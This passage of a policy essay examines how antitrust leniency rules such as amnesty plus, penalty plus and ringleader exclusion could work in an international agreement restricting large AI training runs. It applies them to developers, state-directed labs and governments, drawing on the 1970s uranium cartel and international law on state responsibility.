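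These amounts are invented, and a real model could be worth far more or almost nothing. If a secret run fails, or produces a model no better than those already available, the developer can profit by confessing to it. The plus rules would therefore tend to uncover the less successful violations. An enforcing body that received many confessions shouldn't conclude that developers had no valuable secrets left.

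Larger penalties could change the result, but with the same discount, surcharge and chance of discovery, the penalty for the run would have to exceed about $1.87 billion. If the penalty stayed at $80 million, the surcharge would have to be more than 3,400 percent.

The enforcing body might do better to reduce the value of the secret. For example, it could require developers to document how they trained any model they sell, so that a secretly trained model would be useful only inside the company. If that cut the model's value by nine tenths, keeping the secret would be worth $30 million, and the original discount and surcharge would be enough. The requirement wouldn't prevent some internal uses, such as having the secret model help design a lawful one, but it would still make confession more attractive without a larger discount.

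The partner could also make discovery more likely. If it had an independent 30 percent chance of reporting the run, the total chance of exposure would rise from 10 to 37 percent, still well below the 69 percent needed under the original terms. To reach 69 percent, the partner would have to be about 66 percent likely to report. Amnesty plus gives the partner no direct reason to do so, because it faces no penalty over the data centre that could be reduced. It might still confess under ordinary leniency if it feared that the developer was about to, but it would have less to fear if it knew that the developer gains by staying silent.

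Employees may be a bigger risk to the developer. If 36 people knew about the run and each had an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be about 70 percent, including the 10 percent from inspectors. Their decisions would not be independent, since colleagues influence each other and a developer would choose people it trusted. Still, protecting and paying employees who report could put more pressure on a developer than a larger discount would.

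### Rewarding a second confession

The best argument for amnesty plus is that a prohibited model can remain dangerous long after training ends, because anyone with a copy can use it or pass it on. A confession could help the enforcing body find those copies, so it might be worth a discount even if the case against the developer were already strong. The developer should receive the discount only if it surrenders the model and the training code and names everyone who had access. Since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, the enforcing body should be able to cancel the discount if the developer turns out to have kept one.

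Amnesty plus would also let the enforcing body learn about violations in places where inspectors had no reason to look. In the example, nothing at the data centre points to the partner's country, but the developer could identify the partner in a single interview.

But a discount also makes the first violation cheaper for anyone with a second one to report. Lefouili and Roux's rule would limit this danger by capping the discount at the penalty for the second violation. Forgiving the full $100 million for the data centre would break the rule, because the penalty for the run is only $80 million. Under the rule, the developer could save at most $92 million by confessing, including the expected penalty it avoids, so even the largest discount the rule allows wouldn't persuade it to reveal a secret worth $300 million.

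Low penalties would add to the risk. In the later experiment by Brisset, Cochard and Lambert, cancelling the whole first fine increased collusion when fines were low, and governments may have to accept low penalties to reach a first agreement.

A developer could also keep a minor violation in reserve. Suppose it deliberately leaves a few chips off the register, an offence with a $1 million penalty. If inspectors later find its secret data centre, it reports the chips and claims 20 percent, or $20 million, off the $100 million penalty. Under Lefouili and Roux's rule, it could save no more than $1 million, which would hardly be worth the trouble. Like the Antitrust Division, the enforcing body could further reduce the credit for violations that did little harm or that inspectors would soon have found.

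Requiring prompt disclosure would also prevent this, but it would exclude the confessions that matter most. Managers who approved a secret run knew about it from the first day, so a later confession could never count as prompt. It would be better to give a developer a fixed period after the first finding, perhaps 60 days, to report anything else it has done. The period should be too short for the developer to move copies or wait for its partner to confess first.

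Amnesty plus could also discourage first confessions, as Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg warned, if the same two developers are hiding several violations together. This could happen in AI because relatively few companies can carry out very large training runs. The risk matters less when inspectors find the first violation themselves, as they do in the example.

On balance, amnesty plus is worth offering to developers if its discount never exceeds the penalty for the second violation. It would do little harm when a developer had nothing valuable to hide, and it could expose violations that inspectors would otherwise miss. But governments shouldn't reduce inspections or weaken whistleblower rewards because they expect developers to confess.

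### Punishing silence

Penalty plus would punish a violator for not disclosing a model. That silence can do further harm, because copies of the model may spread while inspectors don't know it exists. Penalty plus also avoids the main danger of amnesty plus, since it never lowers the penalty for a first violation.

The surcharge may have very little effect, however, since it accounts for only $4 million of the $32 million the developer saves by confessing. If discovery were much more likely, the surcharge would add more to that saving, but so would the ordinary penalty.

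Penalty plus could even help the developer keep its secret if it meant losing leniency, as in the model by Marx and colleagues. An AI agreement can avoid this by still offering leniency to a developer that denied the run at first. The agreement could penalize the earlier denial, but the developer's total penalty should always be smaller if it confesses than if it waits for inspectors to find the run.

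Honest mistakes are a more practical difficulty. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts large searches for the best training settings as training runs, and it bans using more than 10²³ operations to train older models further. Two teams in a large company might each spend 6 × 10²² operations on the same older model. Each team would be under the limit, but the company would exceed it if the enforcing body counted their work as one run. Management might not notice until someone added up the records.

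If an enforcing body treated developers as American prosecutors treated Hitachi, it would punish some that had searched for violations in good faith. The surcharge should apply only if senior managers knew about the violation or took steps to avoid finding out. A developer that finds an old mistake and reports it immediately should pay no surcharge.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, which could discourage such reports. A company that had only miscounted its operations would have to admit to conduct that is presumed to be far worse. Negotiators could let a company rebut the presumption by reporting the mistake and opening its records.

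With those safeguards, a modest penalty plus would be reasonable for developers. It wouldn't uncover many violations alone, but it would stop a developer from assuming that a false denial has no consequences.

### What a government does with a confession

Domestic law gives an enforcing body better tools against developers, but a confession under an AI agreement would also reach other countries. Under the draft, a government that learned of a prohibited run would have to report it to the technical body, which the United States and China oversee. A developer in either country that confessed to its own government would have to expect the other country's officials to hear about it. Even limited details could reveal commercially or militarily useful information.

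In the example, the run also took place in the partner's country. Leniency from the developer's own government wouldn't stop the partner's government from penalising it, just as antitrust leniency doesn't bind other prosecutors. The developer would therefore save less than $32 million by confessing unless both governments honoured the same discount. An AI agreement could require members to recognise each other's leniency decisions, but they would first have to trust each other not to protect favoured companies.

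A government might also prefer not to receive the confession. Every member of the draft agreement promises not to permit prohibited runs in its jurisdiction, so a developer's confession is evidence that its government failed to prevent one. If other members would respond with sanctions, officials have a reason to keep the case quiet. The agreement should therefore not penalize a government that promptly reports a private developer's violation and had no part in it.

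### States

A state that hides a training run may value it for military reasons and be willing to accept even a very large fine. Confessing would also show rivals what the state could do, and they might respond with measures outside the agreement. A discount on the agreement's penalty doesn't compensate for those responses.

It is harder to raise penalties for states than for developers because states can refuse to join. In the example, the penalty for the run had to exceed $1.87 billion before the developer would confess. A state that intended to obey the rules could still be falsely accused. If it thought there was a 5 percent chance that inspectors would wrongly find such a run, a penalty of that size would cost it an expected $93 million, even without a surcharge. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would deny non-members access to advanced AI chips and use sanctions where necessary,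 while attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure. But it depends on nearly every country joining, so heavy penalties could weaken the agreement more than they strengthen its enforcement.

Penalty plus would also expose a state to a heavier penalty in a second compliance dispute just after it had lost the first. The state could respond by expelling inspectors or leaving the agreement, which would make any remaining violations harder to find. Penalty plus should therefore not apply to states. Members can instead treat repeated concealment as a reason for tighter inspections, which would improve their chance of finding the next violation.

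A limited version of amnesty plus might still work. After a first finding, the states imposing sanctions could offer to ease them if the offender declared all its other violations by a fixed date and let inspectors check the declaration. A new government that had inherited an unwanted secret project might accept. A government might also accept if it believed foreign intelligence services already knew about its project, because a secret that others have discovered is worth much less. The offer would be more credible if members had agreed on its terms before anyone broke the rules, and if they eased the sanctions in stages as inspectors confirmed each part of the declaration.

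## Ringleader exclusion and the state-directed lab

A government would almost certainly need people who know how to train models to breach an AI agreement, and many of them work for private developers. Whether one of those developers could get leniency for confessing depends partly on how the agreement treats ringleaders. No published proposal appears to apply the ringleader exclusion to AI, but the antitrust evidence suggests that an AI agreement shouldn't bar ringleaders from leniency. It is harder to decide what a lab deserves when its own government directed the breach.

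### Why leaders should stay eligible

The hidden training run in the earlier example had two participants, a developer and a partner that supplied the chips. The partner could tell inspectors when the chips were busy and who paid for them, but perhaps little else. If the agreement barred the developer from leniency as the ringleader, inspectors would lose the witness they most need, and the partner would have less reason to fear that the developer would confess.

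The Antitrust Division's narrow reading of the exclusion wouldn't always prevent this, even though that reading normally leaves both members of a two-firm cartel eligible. A large developer that rents chips from a small supplier is more like the paving contractor that dominates its subcontractors, so the Division would probably call the developer the leader.

Excluding the ringleader from leniency makes more sense when a breach has many participants. An organiser might split a prohibited training run across 100 clusters with different owners, although slow connections between the clusters would lengthen the run. Each cluster could be too small to need declaring under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Any of the 100 owners could report the breach, so inspectors would not need a tip from the organiser. They would still want the organiser's confession, because each owner would know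 only about its own chips and the organiser would have the finished model.

Leniency for leaders also has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have in price fixing. A price fixer can repay its customers, but a developer that surrenders a prohibited model keeps whatever its staff learned by training it, and could end up ahead of competitors that obeyed the rules. This is a good reason to attach harsher terms to a leader's leniency, such as a year or two without approval for large training runs, but not to refuse it altogether, because a leader that stays silent keeps both the knowledge and the model.

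### The uranium cartel

A 1970s uranium cartel shows how hard it can be to tell companies that led a cartel from companies that obeyed a government. The United States didn't allow its power companies to use foreign uranium, so mines elsewhere had lost a large market. Producers from Canada, Australia, Britain, France and South Africa formed the cartel in 1972. According to Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout*, the governments of all those countries except Britain also took part.

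Canada's government needed every Canadian producer to join the uranium export cartel, because the cartel could otherwise have broken Canadian competition law. Gulf Minerals, a subsidiary of the American company Gulf Oil, didn't want to join because it already had a market for its uranium and its parent had to obey American antitrust law. In *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel*, Gray reconstructs what happened from company memos and official minutes. In March 1972 the energy minister told Gulf that he "urgently hoped" it would take part. Gulf's memo of the meeting records a strong hint that the government would compel it to if necessary. By the end of April, Gulf's head office had concluded that refusing would almost certainly bring "severe adverse consequences".

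Other producers asked for the regulation that would bind them. Jack Austin, the deputy energy minister, told them in Johannesburg in May that the government would regulate the industry only if they asked it to. Rio Algom, Denison and the state-owned Eldorado agreed to ask. Austin didn't mention that he already had instructions to draft the regulation. In June he advised the minister that it would protect the producers from lawsuits under competition law. In August the minister set prices and volumes for exports to every country except the United States.

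The cartel became public in 1976 through about 200 pages of documents stolen from an Australian member, not through a confession. That September the Canadian government made disclosing cartel documents, or even talking about them, a crime punishable by up to five years in jail.

American prosecutors charged Gulf Oil with a misdemeanour in 1978. According to *Unsolvable Conflicts*, a chapter of an antitrust casebook, Gulf pleaded no contest and was fined $40,000. The plea left open whether Canada had forced Gulf to join the cartel, which Time had described as one of two important questions in the civil suits against the company.

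Two details would have weakened a claim that Gulf was only following orders. It was a member by June 1972, according to the Supreme Court of New Mexico's *United Nuclear Corp. v. General Atomic Co* (1980), but the minister didn't issue his directive until August. The directive also left out exports to the United States, while the American charge concerned sales to American middlemen. An enforcing body would likewise need to check whether the order came before the breach and whether it covered the conduct.

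The records conflict. According to official minutes of a meeting in May, Gulf's manager, Nick Ediger, agreed to go ahead and take the risk. Ediger wrote in his memo that nobody asked him, "so I kept my mouth shut". Gulf's memos date from the time, which makes them better evidence than later testimony, but the people who wrote them already knew Gulf might have to defend itself in an American court.

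### Who led the breach?

A government could order an unwilling lab to carry out a prohibited training run, much as Canada pressed Gulf to join the cartel. The two could also plan the run together, or the lab could persuade the government that the country needs the model. The antitrust tests give different results in each situation.

| Test | Government orders an unwilling lab | Lab and government plan the run together | Lab persuades the government |
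|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | Bars the government | Bars neither if they are equals | Probably bars neither |
| European notice of 1996 | Bars the government | Could bar both | Bars the lab, and perhaps the government |
| Coercion test | Bars the government | Bars neither | Bars neither |

An unwilling lab stays eligible under every test unless it coerced someone else. If it used the government's order to force a chip supplier to take part, the American rule would bar the lab too. An AI agreement should make an exception for a lab that only passed on an order it couldn't refuse.

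Under the American test, a lab that persuades its government to back a project is hardly the sole driving force if the government then chooses the site, pays for the chips and keeps the project secret. The lab probably is the sole driving force if it misled officials about what it was training.

In the uranium case, Austin had set up the formal request for regulation by Rio Algom, Denison and Eldorado. An enforcing body that relied on that paperwork would have named the companies as the instigators by mistake. The companies still look more like joint planners than victims, because they had told Austin in April that they wouldn't join unless he increased their market shares.

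The Division also requires a confession to be "truly a corporate act" (discussed in question 24 of its January 2023 answers). This condition could give the government a veto over a state-directed lab's corporate confession if officials sit on the lab's board or a ministry must approve its major decisions. An AI agreement should therefore accept a confession from the lab's senior managers without the approval of any official who took part in the breach. Engineers who confess without their managers should receive protection as individuals.

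Question 60 concerns affiliates that control an applicant. For a state-directed lab, the controlling affiliate might be a ministry or a state holding company. Leniency for the lab shouldn't automatically protect the ministry, which should have to confess and cooperate itself. The ministry's conduct also shouldn't count against the lab. If the agreement treated coercion by a controlling ministry as coercion by the lab, a government could make its lab ineligible for leniency by ordering the breach.

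### When the state is responsible

Antitrust officials wrote these tests for companies. International law has separate rules on when a state is responsible for what others do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in articles completed in 2001. Article 8, reproduced in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, makes a state responsible for the conduct of a person or group, which could include a lab, if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State".

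In a case about the contras, US-backed rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the rebels' violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. The court decided that American money, training and equipment didn't amount to that. By the same reasoning, a government that funded a lab and supplied its chips wouldn't be responsible under Article 8 for a prohibited run unless it also directed that run.

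Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an enforcing body could often avoid this problem, because a government that knowingly allowed a prohibited run would be in breach even if it hadn't ordered it. Article 8 would matter mainly in judging how serious the government's role was. A lab that lobbied for an order would still be acting on the state's instructions once it got one. But Article 8 doesn't excuse the lab, and an enforcing body could hold the state responsible while deciding separately whether the lab deserves leniency.

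Articles 17 and 18 apply only between states. They would matter if a powerful country made a smaller ally host a prohibited run. Under Article 17, set out in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, a state that directs and controls another's breach is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the directing state had committed it. A country that never joined the AI agreement could escape responsibility under Article 17, because the agreement's limits wouldn't bind it.

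Article 18 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which covers coercion, has no such condition. A coercing state is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would, "but for the coercion", have been a wrongful act of the coerced state. A country outside the agreement could therefore be responsible for forcing an ally to breach it, even if it wouldn't be responsible for directing the ally to do so. The wording also suggests that coercion may excuse the ally, which supports treating a coerced lab more favourably than a willing one.

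### Four ways to treat the lab

An agreement could exclude the lab from leniency as a ringleader. Some governments can't carry out a large training run without a particular lab's staff, so the lab's refusal could stop the breach. If managers know that taking part will disqualify them from leniency, they have one more reason to refuse. This works only if the lab is free to refuse. Gulf's lawyer told Canadian officials that complying with the host government's laws would be "an overriding consideration". Once a lab that can't refuse has joined, excluding it from leniency makes it more dependent on the government, because it can no longer escape punishment by reporting the breach.

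Or the agreement could admit the lab as a coerced party and exclude the state. This puts the blame on the party that used force. It also makes every lab that receives such an order a possible informant, which might deter governments from giving one. The weakness is that a lab that wanted to train a prohibited model might ask its government for an order to gain legal protection. The Canadian regulation was attractive partly because it offered producers similar protection. An order that the lab requested shouldn't count as coercion unless the lab can show that officials arranged the request.

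Excluding the state entirely would also shut out a new government that wanted to end a secret project it had inherited.

Treating lab and state as one party makes sense when the government actually runs the lab. A ministry then cannot send its lab to confess while denying everything itself, and one settlement can cover the whole breach. But it is hard to decide which labs qualify. The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar question about two state-controlled uranium companies in *R. v. Eldorado Nuclear Ltd* (1983). Uranium Canada's directors and officers were all senior federal officials, and it could act only with cabinet approval. Eldorado also belonged to the government, but its charter let it produce and sell uranium without government direction.

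All seven judges agreed that Uranium Canada shared the state's immunity from prosecution. Five thought Eldorado did too, because a statute made it an agent of the state for all its purposes. The other two disagreed because the government lacked legal control over Eldorado. Many state-directed labs would probably resemble Eldorado, with public money and some independence, or Gulf, which the government didn't own. An agreement that treated those labs and their governments as one party would punish some labs for orders they had resisted and let governments block their confessions.

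The remaining option is to admit every party and reduce the benefit according to each one's role, as American prosecutors do under the 2026 corporate enforcement policy. Every party then keeps some reason to confess, and the enforcing body can correct a mistake about who led by adjusting a discount. A party it wrongly excluded might never come forward.

### A pact between two state-directed labs

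The rules differ most clearly when two governments each order their own lab to take part in a joint training run. Any of the four parties could confess, but under some rules none of them would gain by doing so.

| Rule | Who could still confess |
|---|---|
| Exclude the labs as ringleaders | The two governments, or nobody if the rule also bars coercers |
| Admit the labs and exclude the governments | Either lab |
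| Treat each lab and its government as one party | Either pair, but only if its government agrees |
| Admit everyone and reduce the benefit by role | Any of the four |

A rule that denied leniency to both organisers and coercers could exclude the labs for organising the run and the governments for ordering it. Each participant would then know that none of the others could gain by confessing, as in the groups in Clemens and Rau's experiment where every member became a ringleader.

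The American reading would keep both labs eligible, because neither leads the other, but would bar both governments for coercion. Treating each lab and its government as one party would preserve some rivalry, since each country might fear that the other will confess first. But two governments that trust each other, or that both value the model highly, could agree that neither side will confess. Only a rule that lets labs apply separately from their governments allows a confession against a government's wishes.

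Admitting everyone is therefore the best of the four rules, but the discount for leaders has to be large. Suppose a leader faces an $80 million penalty and would pay half of it, $40 million, for certain if it confessed. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, staying silent costs it an expected $8 million, so it stays silent even if the model is worthless. The table gives the chance of discovery above which confessing is cheaper for such a leader, with and without a 50 percent surcharge for leaders that stay silent and are caught.

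| Reduction for a leader that confesses | No surcharge for silence | 50 percent surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% |
| 100% | Any chance | Any chance |

These are the most favourable figures, because a valuable model would raise every threshold. The 50 to 75 percent reductions that American prosecutors offer under Part II of their policy would probably be too small for a secret training run. A better schedule would give full immunity to a lab that acted under a real order, and a reduction of at least 90 percent to a lab that planned the breach or persuaded its government. A ringleader would also have to surrender the model and accept a temporary ban on large runs. The ban would make confessing less attractive, so it should be short enough that confessing is still worthwhile.

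A government that coerced its lab shouldn't receive full immunity, but it should still be able to earn relief from sanctions in stages. The government and lab should count as one party only where officials make all the decisions, as at Uranium Canada. Even then, the enforcing body should accept confessions from individual employees.

### Immunity abroad and punishment at home

A government that ordered a breach is unlikely to fine its lab for obeying, so leniency is worth something to the lab only if somebody else can punish it. Other countries might seize its foreign assets, refuse to sell it chips or prosecute executives who travel abroad.

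The uranium litigation suggests how limited such penalties can be. Rio Algom, a Canadian member of the cartel, refused to appear in an American lawsuit. After a judge restricted transfers of more than $10,000 out of the country, one of Rio Algom's American subsidiaries sent it about $3.9 million in 481 cheques, each slightly under the limit. A lab with little property abroad would have less to lose and therefore less reason to want immunity.

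Even full immunity from an enforcing body wouldn't protect a lab from its own government. Gulf had this problem when a New Mexico court, in a dispute over uranium contracts, ordered a Gulf partnership to produce cartel records held in Canada, where secrecy rules prohibited their release. Gulf asked Canada's Supreme Court for permission to hand them over, and the court refused in March 1980, according to the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *U.S. Supreme Court Unmoved by Canadian Government Brief on Uranium Marketing*. The partnership lost the New Mexico case by default, and the state's Supreme Court valued the judgment at close to $1 billion.

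The New Mexico court believed that Gulf had deliberately kept the records in Canada to avoid producing them, and so wasn't simply a victim of the two legal systems. In *General Atomic Co. v. Exxon Nuclear Co* (1981), a US District Court put the missing material at about 14,000 documents. The New Mexico court also said that without the records it couldn't tell how far Gulf had acted on the Canadian government's orders. The secrecy rules therefore hid evidence that might have supported Gulf's claim of coercion.

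A government could put an AI lab in the same position by classifying everything about a secret training run. Managers who confessed to foreign inspectors might then face espionage charges, and the lab could lose government contracts or its licence to operate. If confessing saves the lab an expected $8 million in foreign penalties but its government could retaliate by cancelling contracts worth $500 million, a 1.6 percent chance of retaliation cancels out the benefit.

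Members could promise not to punish anyone for confessing, but a government that had already broken the main agreement might well break that promise too. Helping people whom the government can't easily reach would be more useful. Employees who have left the country could receive money and a right to settle elsewhere, and a foreign subsidiary could confess without its parent. The enforcing body could also ask for less information. Inspectors need to know the run's location and size and where every copy is, but they often don't need to know the run's military purpose.

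Confessions would still come mostly from countries where courts can protect a company against the government. A lab in the United States could challenge an order or a cancelled contract in court, but a Chinese lab would be much less likely to succeed. China might therefore expect leniency for state-directed labs to expose American breaches more often than its own, and American officials might object for the same reason. Rewards and safe residence for individuals would only partly correct this imbalance.

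### Using the lab to take the blame

A government might order a breach and then blame the lab. Canada had organised its producers into the uranium cartel, but in July 1981 it charged six of them with conspiracy, according to the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Uranium Firms Charged*. The six included Gulf Minerals, which had resisted joining, and the government's two companies. In 1983 the Supreme Court gave the government's companies immunity because they were agents of the state, which the other four were not.

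The Canadian government may have had reasons other than shifting blame for charging the companies. The charges covered alleged restrictions on competition within Canada, while the government's public case for the cartel had been about exports. In its brief to the US Supreme Court, it had also accepted that judges could examine conduct beyond its own involvement. But the companies' experience should worry any lab that receives a secret order, because officials who approve a breach may later deny their approval or describe it as much narrower than it was.

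Leniency could make this tactic more attractive. A government that expected discovery could report its own lab as a rogue and claim the protection meant for governments that had no part in a developer's breach. To prevent this, the enforcing body should grant the protection only if the government hands over its communications with the lab and lets inspectors interview the staff in private, preferably abroad. A government that refused would face the ordinary penalties.

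The lab also needs a chance to respond. If only the first to confess could receive leniency, as in antitrust, the government could order the run, report it before the lab did and leave the lab to face the penalty. The race to confess should therefore be between countries, or between labs in different countries. If a government reports its own lab, the lab should still be able to receive full immunity by proving that it acted under an order it didn't seek.

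Labs could misuse this protection by inventing orders, particularly after a change of government. The Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that defendants in the uranium lawsuits also claimed foreign governments had compelled them. An enforcing body should give most weight to records from before the run began, such as written objections or legal advice. A lab that can produce only its managers' recollections should be eligible for the leader's discount, but not for full immunity.
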